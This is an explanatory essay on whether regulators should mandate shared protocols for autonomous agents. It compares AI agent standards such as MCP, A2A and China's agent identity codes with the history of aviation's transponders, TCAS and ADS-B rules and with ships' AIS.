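# Should regulators mandate shared communication protocols among autonomous agents?

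## What a shared protocol is and what a mandate requires

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages. Autonomous agents, meaning machines or programs that choose and take actions without step-by-step human direction, need one whenever they deal with agents from a different maker. A mandate is a legal duty to carry, use or support something, with a penalty or loss of access for anyone who does not. Governments sometimes mandate protocols. Aircraft in much of the world's busy airspace must broadcast their position through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), and large ships must do the same through AIS (the Automatic Identification System). US regulators proposed a similar duty for cars, called V2V (vehicle-to-vehicle messaging), but later withdrew it. People still steer most of these vehicles, but the messaging is of the same kind that autonomous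 agents need. Regulators therefore have a good deal of experience with whether to require a shared protocol, a question that now arises for software agents.

The question of whether to mandate shared protocols arises now because AI agents, which are programs driven by an AI model that plan and act through tools, websites or other agents, have begun to interact with unfamiliar people and systems. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar writes that agents already book travel, compare prices, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people. He asks who or what is on the other end of such a transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, so he has an interest in the answer, but his question is fair.

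Governments have started to respond in different ways. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which warned of a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption if agents lack interoperability (the ability of systems from different makers to exchange messages and act on them correctly). NIST plans to help industry write its own standards, support open-source protocols and fund research on agent security and identity, but it proposes no legal duty. China has gone further. Its standards administration released seven guidance documents on agent interconnection in June 2026 and plans to make one part, the agent identity code, compulsory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standards.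 By late July more than 2,000 agents had such codes, according to 每日经济新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), an article in a Chinese business daily.

### Four layers

"A common protocol" can refer to one or more of four layers. The channel is the path a message travels, such as a radio frequency or a web connection. The message format specifies which items a message contains, their order, and what each one means. Proof of identity lets the receiver check who sent the message. The agreed response determines what the receiver does next.

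A driver who wants to change lanes switches on the turn signal. Vehicle rules fix the channel (a lamp that other drivers can see) and the format (it flashes on the side toward which the car will move). The lamp doesn't prove who is signaling. Identification relies on a separate system of number plates and registries, which the driver behind rarely consults. Traffic rules generally don't oblige that driver to make room either, so one person slows down and another closes the gap, even though both understood the signal. For an ambulance siren, the law in most countries also fixes the response by requiring drivers to give way, but the sound still doesn't prove who is driving.

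Designers of AI agent protocols already separate the message format from the channel that carries it. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes NLIP, a standard that defines the messages agents exchange. These messages can travel over any of several existing channels, including ordinary web connections and a message-queue system common in business software. A regulator could require the NLIP format without specifying a channel.

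Identity can also be separated from communication between agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats "identity binding" as its own function, with two steps. The first authenticates a person or company, and the second links that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the agent could reveal only that a real person is responsible for it. China's seven documents similarly have separate parts for identity codes, identity management, the description of an agent's abilities, discovery, interaction and tool use. If the compulsory part stays limited to the identity code, Chinese law will standardize that layer and let developers choose the format their agents use to communicate.

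The agreed response is the least specified part of current protocols. The best known are MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent), which lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) observes that MCP covers what an agent can do, but not how agents should behave toward each other. A2A goes a little further. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that it gives every task a defined course from submission to completion, with branches for failure, missing input and cases that need a human's approval. This defines how two agents report on a task, but not whether the task is allowed or who is responsible if it goes wrong. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) calls these protocols "useful carriers" that do not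 by themselves solve authorization, policy or accountability.

The word "layer" has another meaning in this field. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes a stack with MCP in the layer between agent and tool, A2A in the layer between agents, and other projects handling discovery and secure transport. That stack sorts protocols by what they connect, whereas the four layers above divide up a single exchange and therefore apply to MCP, A2A and a ship's radio.

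### The arithmetic of a common format

The most concrete argument for sharing a protocol concerns the format layer, and it is a matter of counting. Suppose N systems each need to use M services, and every pair speaks its own private format. Someone then has to write and maintain a connector for each pair, which makes N × M connectors. If all of them adopt one format, each system and each service needs a single connector to that format, for a total of N + M. With 20 AI systems and 500 services, the figures are:

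- without a common format, 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors;
- with one, 20 + 500 = 520.

The gap widens as the population grows. A twenty-first AI system would need 500 new connectors without a shared protocol and one with it. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes this as the problem that MCP addresses. The number of connections grows even faster among agents that deal with each other as equals, since n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 500 agents there are 124,750 possible pairs, but a shared format would need only 500 implementations.

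These figures are upper bounds. Few systems need every service, and a connector between two similar formats may take an afternoon to write. More importantly for the question of a mandate, the total is the same no matter who wrote the format or why people adopted it. MCP began as one company's release, and that company's main competitors adopted it within months without a legal requirement. If two rival formats survived and every party supported both, the total would be 1,040 connectors, twice 520 but still about a tenth of 10,000. The count is therefore a strong argument for having few formats, but a much weaker one for having exactly one or for a legal mandate.

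It also leaves out trust. Lotfi and colleagues note that when agents from different companies share no standard, their makers must build custom connectors and negotiate by hand what each side will believe about the other. A common format removes the need for custom connectors, but the negotiation over trust belongs to the identity and response layers, where no comparable formula exists.

### Four kinds of duty

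A legislator who has chosen a layer must still decide what people have to do about it.

A duty to transmit requires a party to send certain messages, such as an aircraft's broadcast of its position. It is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector with a receiver can tell who isn't transmitting. Transmitting mostly benefits others, which is one reason a party may not do it voluntarily. China's planned identity code seems closest to this kind of duty, since SESEC expects that every AI agent operating in the country may soon need a unique identifier.

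A duty to receive requires a party to carry equipment or software that picks up other parties' messages. It does not require anyone to act on them, so a navigator with a working display can comply without ever looking at it.

The duty to respond in a set way is the most intrusive for whoever is in control, because the rule determines part of their decision. It also makes false messages more dangerous. A sceptical operator who is allowed to use judgment may ignore a forged warning, but if the law demands immediate obedience, the forger can control the response. Anyone who proposes this duty therefore also has to specify the identity layer or explain why forgery is unlikely.

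A duty to accept messages from rivals is meant to limit market power more than to prevent collisions. In many countries, for example, telephone law requires a phone company to connect calls from a competitor's customers. A rule about format alone does not open a closed platform, because a firm could adopt the common format and still refuse every message from a competitor's agents. But careful operators also refuse messages to keep out fraudulent agents. A workable duty therefore has to list the acceptable grounds for refusal, and most disputes would probably be about that list.

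These duties also differ in how much their usefulness depends on other people's compliance. Chan and colleagues note that a communication protocol is useful only if both parties can use it, and that an agent's ID helps only if others can recognise it. They contrast these with tools that let a user oversee an agent or undo its actions, which work even if nobody else has them. A buyer therefore has good reason to pay for an undo function but little reason to be the first to adopt an ID that no counterparty reads. This weak incentive to go first is an argument for some kind of coordination, such as a mandate.

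### Results, methods and legal force

Rules also differ in how much they prescribe. A performance standard specifies the required result and leaves the technology open, while a design standard specifies the technology. In Circular A-119, its guidance on how federal agencies should use standards, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible and adds that many standards mix the two.

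For most products the preference is easy to follow. A rule that a ladder must hold a given weight works whether the ladder is wood or aluminium, because ladders don't have to work with one another. The preference is harder to follow for protocols, which have to connect different developers' products. Suppose a rule required every AI agent to be able to prove which company answers for it. Two developers could each comply by using an identity system that the other's agents cannot read, and their agents would still be unable to identify each other. The US proposal for cars raised a similar problem, since two incompatible radio technologies, DSRC and C-V2X, could each carry the messages.

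OMB's definition allows a performance standard to specify "interface and interchangeability characteristics", so a regulator could fix exactly what passes between two agents without specifying how either one works inside. This leaves a good deal less open than the phrase "performance standard" suggests, because someone still has to choose the interface.

A government need not set the standard. A voluntary consensus standard comes from a body that meets the conditions in OMB's circular: open participation, a balance of interests, due process, a route for appeals, and general agreement short of unanimity. A de facto standard is one that most of the market uses, whatever its origin. A legal mandate makes a standard compulsory, and often the standard already exists. US agencies can incorporate an outside standard into a regulation by reference, so a text that engineers drafted for voluntary use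 becomes binding. A 1995 statute requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-written ones unless that would be unlawful or impractical. If no voluntary consensus standard is suitable, the circular directs agencies to consider other widely used standards before writing their own. A US mandate for AI agents would therefore probably start from an industry protocol. China's standards administration is taking a similar path with its own text, issuing guidance first and making part of it binding later.

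A law that requires compliance with a technical specification leaves the specification's optional provisions optional. Specifications mark their provisions with words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY, and of these only MUST is obligatory. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A marks critical security controls as SHOULD or MAY. One example is the signature on an Agent Card, the file in which an A2A agent describes its identity, skills, address and login requirements. A law that said only "comply with A2A" would leave that signature optional. To make it compulsory, the regulator would have to require it explicitly or persuade the protocol's maintainers to change the word to MUST.

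Regulators can also set compulsory rules for how agents behave without specifying which protocol they use. A notice from the Chinese standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), schedules work on 29 compulsory national standards, the first of which covers basic security requirements for agent applications.

### Cooperative and independent sensing

Every duty to transmit relies on cooperative sensing, in which one party learns about another from what the other transmits. In independent sensing, the observer uses radar, cameras or similar equipment to detect the other party without its help. Aviation uses both. SKYbrary's *Surveillance*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, explains that primary radar sends out a pulse and times the reflection, so it detects an aircraft whatever equipment the aircraft carries. Secondary radar sends a query and depends on a reply from a device on board,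 the transponder. With ADS-B, the aircraft determines its own position and broadcasts it without being queried.

Only primary radar counts as independent sensing here, because only primary radar can find an aircraft that stays silent. But controllers also call secondary radar "independent", because the ground station calculates the position, even though the aircraft has to reply. The eATM Portal's *Solution #114 — Cooperative Surveillance ADS-B / WAM*, a European air traffic planning page, labels systems of this type "cooperative independent" and ADS-B "cooperative dependent".

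In cooperative sensing, the message can include information that a reflection can't reveal, such as the aircraft's identity and the altitude its crew has selected. It can also be more current. A typical long-range radar updates about six times a minute, according to SKYbrary, whereas ADS-B often updates every second.

The weaknesses come from the same source. In a country with no primary radar, a failed transponder makes the aircraft vanish from the controller's screen. If ADS-B is the only source and the onboard equipment miscalculates, the controller may realise the position is wrong but have no good way to find the right one. According to SKYbrary, it is also technically possible with ADS-B alone to make a nonexistent aircraft appear.

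AI agents depend more on cooperative sensing than aircraft do. Under A2A, the client agent hands a task to a remote agent and sees only what that agent reports about its reasoning, tools and progress. Lotfi and colleagues add that the client has no mechanism to verify what the remote agent does with the task, and that the skills listed on an Agent Card are the agent's own unverified claims. A company can run some independent checks, such as comparing a returned document with its own records, looking at payment data, or watching for odd patterns in traffic to its website. Most of these checks work only after the agent has acted, whereas radar can detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting while there is still time to turn.

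## Aviation: transponders, collision avoidance and ADS-B

ADS-B is the latest addition to a radio exchange that civil aircraft have used for more than half a century. Each addition left the older ones working, so a new airliner can still detect a light aircraft with decades-old equipment.

### From interrogation to broadcast

A secondary radar on the ground sends a pair of pulses at 1030 MHz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1090 MHz. The gap between the pulses determines what the transponder sends back. A gap of 8 microseconds is a Mode A interrogation, and the reply is a four-digit code that a controller has assigned to the flight. A gap of 21 microseconds is Mode C, and the reply is the aircraft's altitude in steps of 100 feet. The radar calculates distance from the delay before the reply, and direction from where its antenna is pointing.

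Modes A and C have two weaknesses. The code has four digits, each from 0 to 7, which gives 4,096 codes, too few for every aircraft to keep one permanently. Every transponder in the beam also answers every interrogation, so replies from neighbouring aircraft can overlap and become unreadable. Mode S (for "selective") deals with both problems. Each aircraft has its own 24-bit address, one of about 16.8 million, and a radar can interrogate one address at a time. Aircraft can also use Mode S messages to send data to each other, which collision avoidance depends on.

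ADS-B works without interrogation. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its GPS position, altitude, ground speed and other data at least once a second, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft, and most systems show them on a traffic display.

All of these modes define the channel and the message format. The address identifies an aircraft, but nothing proves that the address is genuine, and no mode specifies what a pilot should do with the information. A separate system, TCAS, adds an agreed response.

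### How TCAS makes two aircraft agree

TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) puts the interrogator on board the aircraft, so it works without ground equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, measures how far away they are, and divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until their closest approach. For two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, the estimate is 30 seconds.

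The first warning is a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the more capable version, TCAS II, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. These instructions never include turns, because TCAS II can't measure the other aircraft's direction precisely enough.

Two aircraft that both climb are no safer than before, so their TCAS units coordinate over Mode S:

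1. One unit, on aircraft A, is usually first to classify the other aircraft as a threat. It picks the direction that should give more vertical separation, say a climb.
2. A's unit sends aircraft B a message that rules out a climb for B, and repeats it every second while the advisory lasts.
3. When B's unit identifies the threat, it checks for such a message before choosing. It finds one and selects a descent, even if a climb would have looked better from B's position.

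Occasionally both units choose before either receives the other's message, and both may select a climb. The unit with the higher Mode S address then reverses its choice. Both units compare the same two addresses, so they reach the same answer without a third party. The rule is arbitrary, but every unit must use the same one.

The system requires addresses to be unique and correct. The NTSB found that an Army helicopter had been switching intermittently between its assigned address and a wrong one for more than a year without anyone noticing. The error probably posed little risk in this case, because the helicopter had no TCAS and two aircraft are very unlikely to share an address in the same area.

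How much TCAS II can do depends on what the other aircraft carries. The NTSB report reproduces guidance on this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What a TCAS II crew receives |
|---|---|
| No transponder, or transponder off | No protection |
| Transponder without altitude | Traffic advisory only |
| Transponder with altitude | Traffic and resolution advisories |
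| Active TCAS II | Traffic advisory and coordinated resolution advisory |

An airliner's passengers therefore benefit from the altitude-reporting transponder in a small private aircraft, even though the transponder does not warn the private pilot of the airliner.

### Cerritos and Überlingen

The NTSB asked the FAA as early as 1969 to support a low-cost collision avoidance system for all civil aircraft, but the requirement came only after an accident. On 31 August 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 descending toward Los Angeles hit a single-engine Piper Cherokee over the suburb of Cerritos, killing 82 people, including 15 on the ground. The Piper had strayed into controlled airspace without permission, and its transponder didn't report altitude.

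Congress ordered TCAS II for larger airliners in 1987, and the FAA issued its final rule in January 1989. But if the DC-9 had carried TCAS II, the crew would have received at most a traffic advisory, because the Piper wasn't sending its altitude. The FAA therefore also required altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports. Airlines had to install TCAS II, while the transponder rule applied mostly to private owners, whose aircraft had to report their altitude to the airlines' equipment.

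A collision in 2002 exposed a different weakness. On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two crew were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller working alone in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the 757's TCAS issued one to descend. The 757 crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who couldn't see either TCAS instruction and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

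The TCAS units had communicated correctly and coordinated opposite manoeuvres, but the Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions. German investigators found that the rules on which one took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. Engineers also revised the TCAS software to better recognise when both aircraft are moving the same way and reverse the instructions. A required response makes people safer only if it takes priority over competing instructions and everyone knows that it does.

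### The 2010 ADS-B Out rule

The FAA published *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* on 28 May 2010 and gave aircraft owners almost ten years to comply, until 1 January 2020. The rule covers most controlled airspace, including nearly everything above 10,000 feet and the areas around busy airports.

The ADS-B Out performance rule is also partly a design standard, since it specifies the radio links. According to Aviation Today's *Publication Of ADS-B Out Performance Rule Starts The Clock Toward 2020* (2010), above 18,000 feet aircraft must use the 1090 MHz link, an extension of Mode S. Below that, they may use either 1090 MHz or 978 MHz. Countries around the world accept the 1090 MHz link. The 978 MHz link is legal only in the United States, but it also delivers free weather information to pilots who can receive it.

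A receiver built for one link can't read the other. The FAA solved this with ground stations that translate messages from each link and rebroadcast them on the other. Ground stations also broadcast the radar positions of aircraft that have a transponder but no ADS-B Out. Regulators can allow two incompatible links if someone pays for translation between them, although a pilot outside ground station coverage doesn't receive the translated messages.

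The FAA's estimates made the economic case look narrow. According to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, the FAA put the benefits at $6.8 to $8.5 billion and the costs at $3.3 billion or more. But most of the benefits would come late, so when future amounts are discounted at 7% a year, the benefits fall to between $2.1 and $2.7 billion, against costs of at least $2.2 billion. The benefits GAO lists are savings in fuel and time, lower carbon dioxide emissions and the value of extra flights, and do not include avoided collisions.

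The costs and benefits also fell on different people. The FAA acknowledged that operators of small piston-engine aircraft would have to equip about 150,000 aircraft at significant cost and would get minimal benefits. It considered exempting them but decided not to. It also rejected a similar exemption for small airlines, arguing that a mixed fleet would force it to run two surveillance systems. The FAA later reduced the cost slightly by offering $500 rebates to some owners of light aircraft.

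An aircraft without ADS-B Out may still fly, but it can't enter the covered airspace unless controllers authorise it. Balloons, gliders and aircraft built without an electrical system have exceptions. Losing access to this airspace would put an airline out of business, and airlines equipped almost all their aircraft. Shortly after the deadline, more than 100,000 US aircraft had ADS-B Out. The country has roughly 200,000 private and business aircraft, but many owners who haven't equipped theirs rarely fly where the rule applies, so the share of the fleet that carries the device understates compliance.

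The rule was designed around what controllers needed and did not require ADS-B In. Aviation Today reports that the FAA accepted a single antenna on the underside of the aircraft as the minimum for air traffic control, along with a level of position accuracy that would not fully support some cockpit uses. The FAA then encouraged pilots to install ADS-B In but left the choice to them. In November 2024, two months before an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington, the NTSB pressed for a requirement on some passenger flights, and the FAA replied that current rules were adequate.

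### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

The NTSB's chairwoman described the sequence to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter about the jet, but the helicopter's crew didn't receive the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning his crew would avoid the jet by eye. With about 17 seconds left, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. As he spoke,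 someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

It was dark, and each aircraft was hard to distinguish from the city lights behind it. Homendy cites a model of daytime flying. In that model, when two aircraft close at 120 knots, a pilot's chance of having seen the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

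TCAS worked as designed but didn't prevent the collision. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact, but they were trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS didn't issue a resolution advisory because it suppresses these below 900 feet on descent to avoid false alarms, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

#### A transmitter that didn't transmit

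The helicopter wasn't broadcasting ADS-B Out, for two reasons. US rules exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions, and the Army brigade's procedures applied this exemption to training flights along mission routes. The accident flight was a pilot's annual evaluation. The procedures also barred crews from changing transponder modes in flight.

The other reason was a wrong setting. According to the NTSB, the crew switched the transponder to Mode S about eight minutes before the collision, probably so that controllers and other aircraft would receive ADS-B. This should have started the broadcast, but the setting prevented it. The helicopter had sent no ADS-B data in the previous two years. McKenny (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that seven other Black Hawks in the battalion had no recent history of transmitting either.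 The Army had no recurring check that would have caught this, and a duty to transmit is not easy to enforce without one.

The NTSB found that the helicopter's failure to transmit ADS-B Out did not contribute to the accident. Its transponder was still replying to radar, so the controller could see the helicopter, and ADS-B Out would not have appreciably changed the timing of his conflict alert. The jet had no ADS-B In, so it couldn't have received the broadcast.

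#### What a receiver might have changed

The investigators simulated what the jet's crew would have heard from an ADS-B In system with spoken alerts. The first alert would have come 59 seconds before the collision: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." A second would have come 35 seconds before the collision. Both would have come earlier than the TCAS warning and told the crew where to look. The helicopter's ADS-B broadcast was missing, so a real system would have had to rely on ground stations to relay the helicopter's radar position.

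The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could show ADS-B traffic, and the simulation suggests that the app would have issued an alert 48 seconds before impact. But the tablets were probably strapped to their thighs, and the sound didn't feed into their helmets. The NTSB thinks it unlikely that the pilots were using them to monitor traffic while flying low at night. It therefore recommended ADS-B In with an alert that the crew can hear, which goes further than a requirement to receive the signals.

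ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports Homendy's view that the collision would have been avoided if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. The final report concludes more cautiously that better information "could have enabled" the jet's crew to act earlier. The caution seems right, because a crew that hears an alert still has to find the other aircraft or decide to move without seeing it.

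The investigators also simulated ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, which combines transponder replies with ADS-B In. The version for airplanes would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but its current settings would still have suppressed the instruction to manoeuvre. When they changed the settings to allow instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Much of the possible gain therefore came from changing when the system tells pilots to manoeuvre, rather than from the extra information.

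NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) ranks airspace design and poor safety oversight above equipment as causes of the accident. The FAA had let helicopters fly routes directly beneath an approach path, relying mainly on pilots' eyesight to keep aircraft apart. Its radar data for January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 cases in which an airplane and a helicopter on those routes came within 500 feet of each other, but the FAA hadn't used the data to track such encounters before the accident.

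### The ROTOR and ALERT Acts

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act (Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform Act), which would have required ADS-B In and narrowed the military exception. Most House members voted for it in February 2026, but it failed because the procedure used required a two-thirds majority. In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act (Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act), which was meant to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations.

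Negotiators agreed on the rules for civil aircraft on 17 November 2026 but were still arguing about military ones (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a full agreement on 7 December. Aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out would need working ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

EconoTimes' *Congressional Package Would Require ADS-B In by Dec. 31, 2031* (2026) reports that civil turbine airplanes that weigh more than 12,500 pounds or carry TCAS would generally need a built-in cockpit system, while other aircraft could use portable receivers and displays. Some operators could get up to two more years to install the built-in version, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, had argued for built-in systems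 over portable ones, and the helicopter crew's tablets support its case. But a portable receiver costs a private owner far less, and requiring built-in equipment on every aircraft would probably have met much stronger opposition.

The military exception would remain but cover fewer flights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says that routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, so the accident flight, a proficiency check, would have had to broadcast. The agreement also provides for annual compliance reviews of agencies that use the exception. These reviews might have revealed the Black Hawks' faulty settings.

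None of this was law as of 8 December 2026. Congress still had to pass the agreement, probably as part of a year-end spending package, and the president had to sign it. The FAA would then have a year to propose the detailed rule. Of the investigators' 50 recommendations, 47 remained open, according to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*.

### False targets and false positions

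ADS-B messages are neither signed nor encrypted, so anyone with a suitable radio can read them and anyone with a suitable transmitter can forge them. Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon demonstrated this in a laboratory in 2012 with an off-the-shelf software radio. A false target could make a controller redirect real aircraft around empty sky, and a flood of false targets could make the controller's display useless.

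Adding a signature now would be difficult. A message on the 1090 MHz link has 112 bits, 56 of which carry content. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, so it would fill ten more messages on an already crowded frequency. Every country would also have to agree on who issues the keys, and aircraft owners worldwide would have to replace or update their equipment. The mandate spread a format with no proof of identity so widely that adding it now would be very expensive.

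Interference with GPS causes a different problem, because the sender is genuine but its position is missing or wrong. If someone jams the signal, the aircraft loses its satellite position and ADS-B stops broadcasting a usable one. If someone spoofs GPS by sending false satellite signals, the aircraft may broadcast the wrong position. Airline crews have encountered both jamming and spoofing near war zones in recent years, as have ships at sea. In 2024, tracking websites showed airliners over the eastern Mediterranean as being at Beirut airport when they were far from it. A signature on the ADS-B message would not help, since it would prove only which aircraft had sent the wrong position.

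Controllers therefore need a way to check positions that doesn't depend on the aircraft's own GPS. Radar is one, and the FAA kept part of its radar network for this reason. Another is multilateration, in which several ground stations record exactly when the same signal arrives. The time differences show how much farther the aircraft is from one station than from another. Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond, so a signal that reaches station B 10 microseconds after station A came from a point about 3 kilometres farther from B than from A. Each pair of stations narrows the aircraft's position to a curved surface, and with four stations the surfaces generally meet at one point. If someone on the ground imitates an airliner, the arrival times give the transmitter's location instead of the position in the message.

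Multilateration also works with ordinary Mode S replies, so public websites could show the Black Hawk's track even though it wasn't broadcasting ADS-B. Unlike primary radar, multilateration can't find an aircraft that transmits nothing.

ACAS X interrogates the other aircraft's transponder and compares the reply with the ADS-B position. If they disagree, it relies on the reply. The simpler ADS-B alerting system for light aircraft has no such protection, according to the NTSB. But transponder replies aren't authenticated either. In March 2025, several crews approaching the same Washington airport received TCAS warnings about aircraft that didn't exist. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment on a similar frequency. False signals matter more for TCAS than for a traffic display because, since Überlingen, the rules have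 required pilots to obey TCAS instructions.

### Fees and tracking

Open broadcasts also let the public track where people fly. A hobbyist can receive ADS-B with equipment costing less than $100, and volunteers pool their data on websites that cover much of the world. The aircraft's address can be matched to its registration, and often to its owner's name. Journalists have used this data to study government flights, and a student used it to post the movements of Elon Musk's jet on Twitter, which suspended the account in December 2022.

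The FAA offers two partial remedies. Owners can ask it to withhold their flights from the data it shares with tracking companies, though this has no effect on private receivers. For flights within the United States, they can also apply for a temporary address that the public registry doesn't link to them. Collision avoidance still works because the temporary address is unique, and other pilots don't need to know whose it is.

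Landing fees have caused a separate dispute. Some US airports or their contractors use ADS-B data to identify private aircraft that have landed, then bill the owners. The airports' case is reasonable, since they are entitled to charge for runway use and the broadcast is a cheap and accurate way to find out who used the runway. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, replies that the government required the equipment for safety and that owners never agreed to its use for billing. The Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would restrict this use.

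The pilots' objection is strongest where ADS-B is voluntary. With narrow exceptions, US rules require any aircraft that has ADS-B Out to keep it transmitting at all times, even in airspace where it isn't compulsory. A light aircraft owner who flies only between small country airports can therefore avoid automated billing by not installing it, but if they install it for safety, they have to leave it on and be billed.

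## Shipping: the Automatic Identification System

AIS does for ships roughly what ADS-B does for aircraft. A ship gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it by radio, and any vessel or shore station in range can pick it up. The international rule requires ships to receive these messages as well as send them, while the US rule for aircraft requires only sending.

### How ships share two channels

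A position report contains the ship's nine-digit identity number (Maritime Mobile Service Identity, or MMSI), its position, speed, course and heading, and a status such as "at anchor". A longer message every six minutes adds the ship's name, type, size and destination. Crews enter the status and destination by hand, so these are often out of date.

All of this travels on two radio channels, at 161.975 and 162.025 MHz, at 9,600 bits per second. If two nearby ships transmitted on the same channel at once, receivers might read neither, and the open sea has no central station to assign turns. AIS therefore divides each minute on each channel into 2,250 time slots. A slot lasts about 27 milliseconds and holds 256 bits, enough for one position report. Ships reserve slots as follows:

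1. A ship's AIS unit listens for a minute and notes which slots other ships have reserved.
2. It picks free slots for its own reports.
3. Each report announces the slot the ship will use next, so every unit in range treats that slot as taken.

A large ship at anchor reports its position every 3 minutes. Under way, it reports every 10 seconds at up to 14 knots, every 6 seconds at up to 23 knots and every 2 seconds above that, with shorter intervals when it turns. A ship that reports every 10 seconds uses 6 slots a minute, so the two channels, with 4,500 slots a minute between them, have room for 750 such ships within range of one another. When there aren't enough free slots, a unit reuses those of the most distant ships it can detect, so crews first lose the signals of the ships they least need to track.

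AIS specifies the channel and the message format but does not verify who is transmitting. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) notes that nothing authenticates the MMSI, a ship's identifying number, and that anyone with an ordinary software-defined radio can transmit valid reports under any number. AIS also does not coordinate how ships respond to each other, as TCAS does for aircraft. The officer on watch decides, following the same collision regulations as before AIS.

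### The carriage rule

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the requirement in 2000 as part of regulation 19 in chapter V of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, it covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards that stay in domestic waters, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.)

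IMO originally adopted a phased schedule that started with new ships in July 2002 and passenger ships in July 2003. Existing cargo ships on international voyages would follow in order of size, and the smallest had until July 2007. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted to know which ships were approaching their coasts. IMO's *Guidance to Port State Control Officers on the Non-Security Related Elements* (2004) records that a conference in London accelerated the schedule in December 2002. Most cargo ships then had to fit AIS no later than 31 December 2004, according to MarineLink's *SOLAS amendments and ISPS Code enter into force on 1 July 2004*. For the smallest, this was two and a half years earlier than the original deadline. The same conference adopted the ISPS Code, a set of security rules for ships and ports, and the United States issued its own AIS rule in 2003 under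 the heading of maritime security.

Ships must keep AIS on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. IMO's operating guidelines also let a master switch it off if leaving it on might endanger the ship's safety or security. The master should record the reason in the logbook and switch AIS back on once the danger has passed. Enforcement falls largely to the country where the ship is registered. In Panama, which has one of the largest registries, officials receive an automatic alert when a ship's signals stop. Riviera's *Owners will be sanctioned for switching off AIS* reports fines of up to $10,000 for deliberate deactivation, and the ship can lose its registration.

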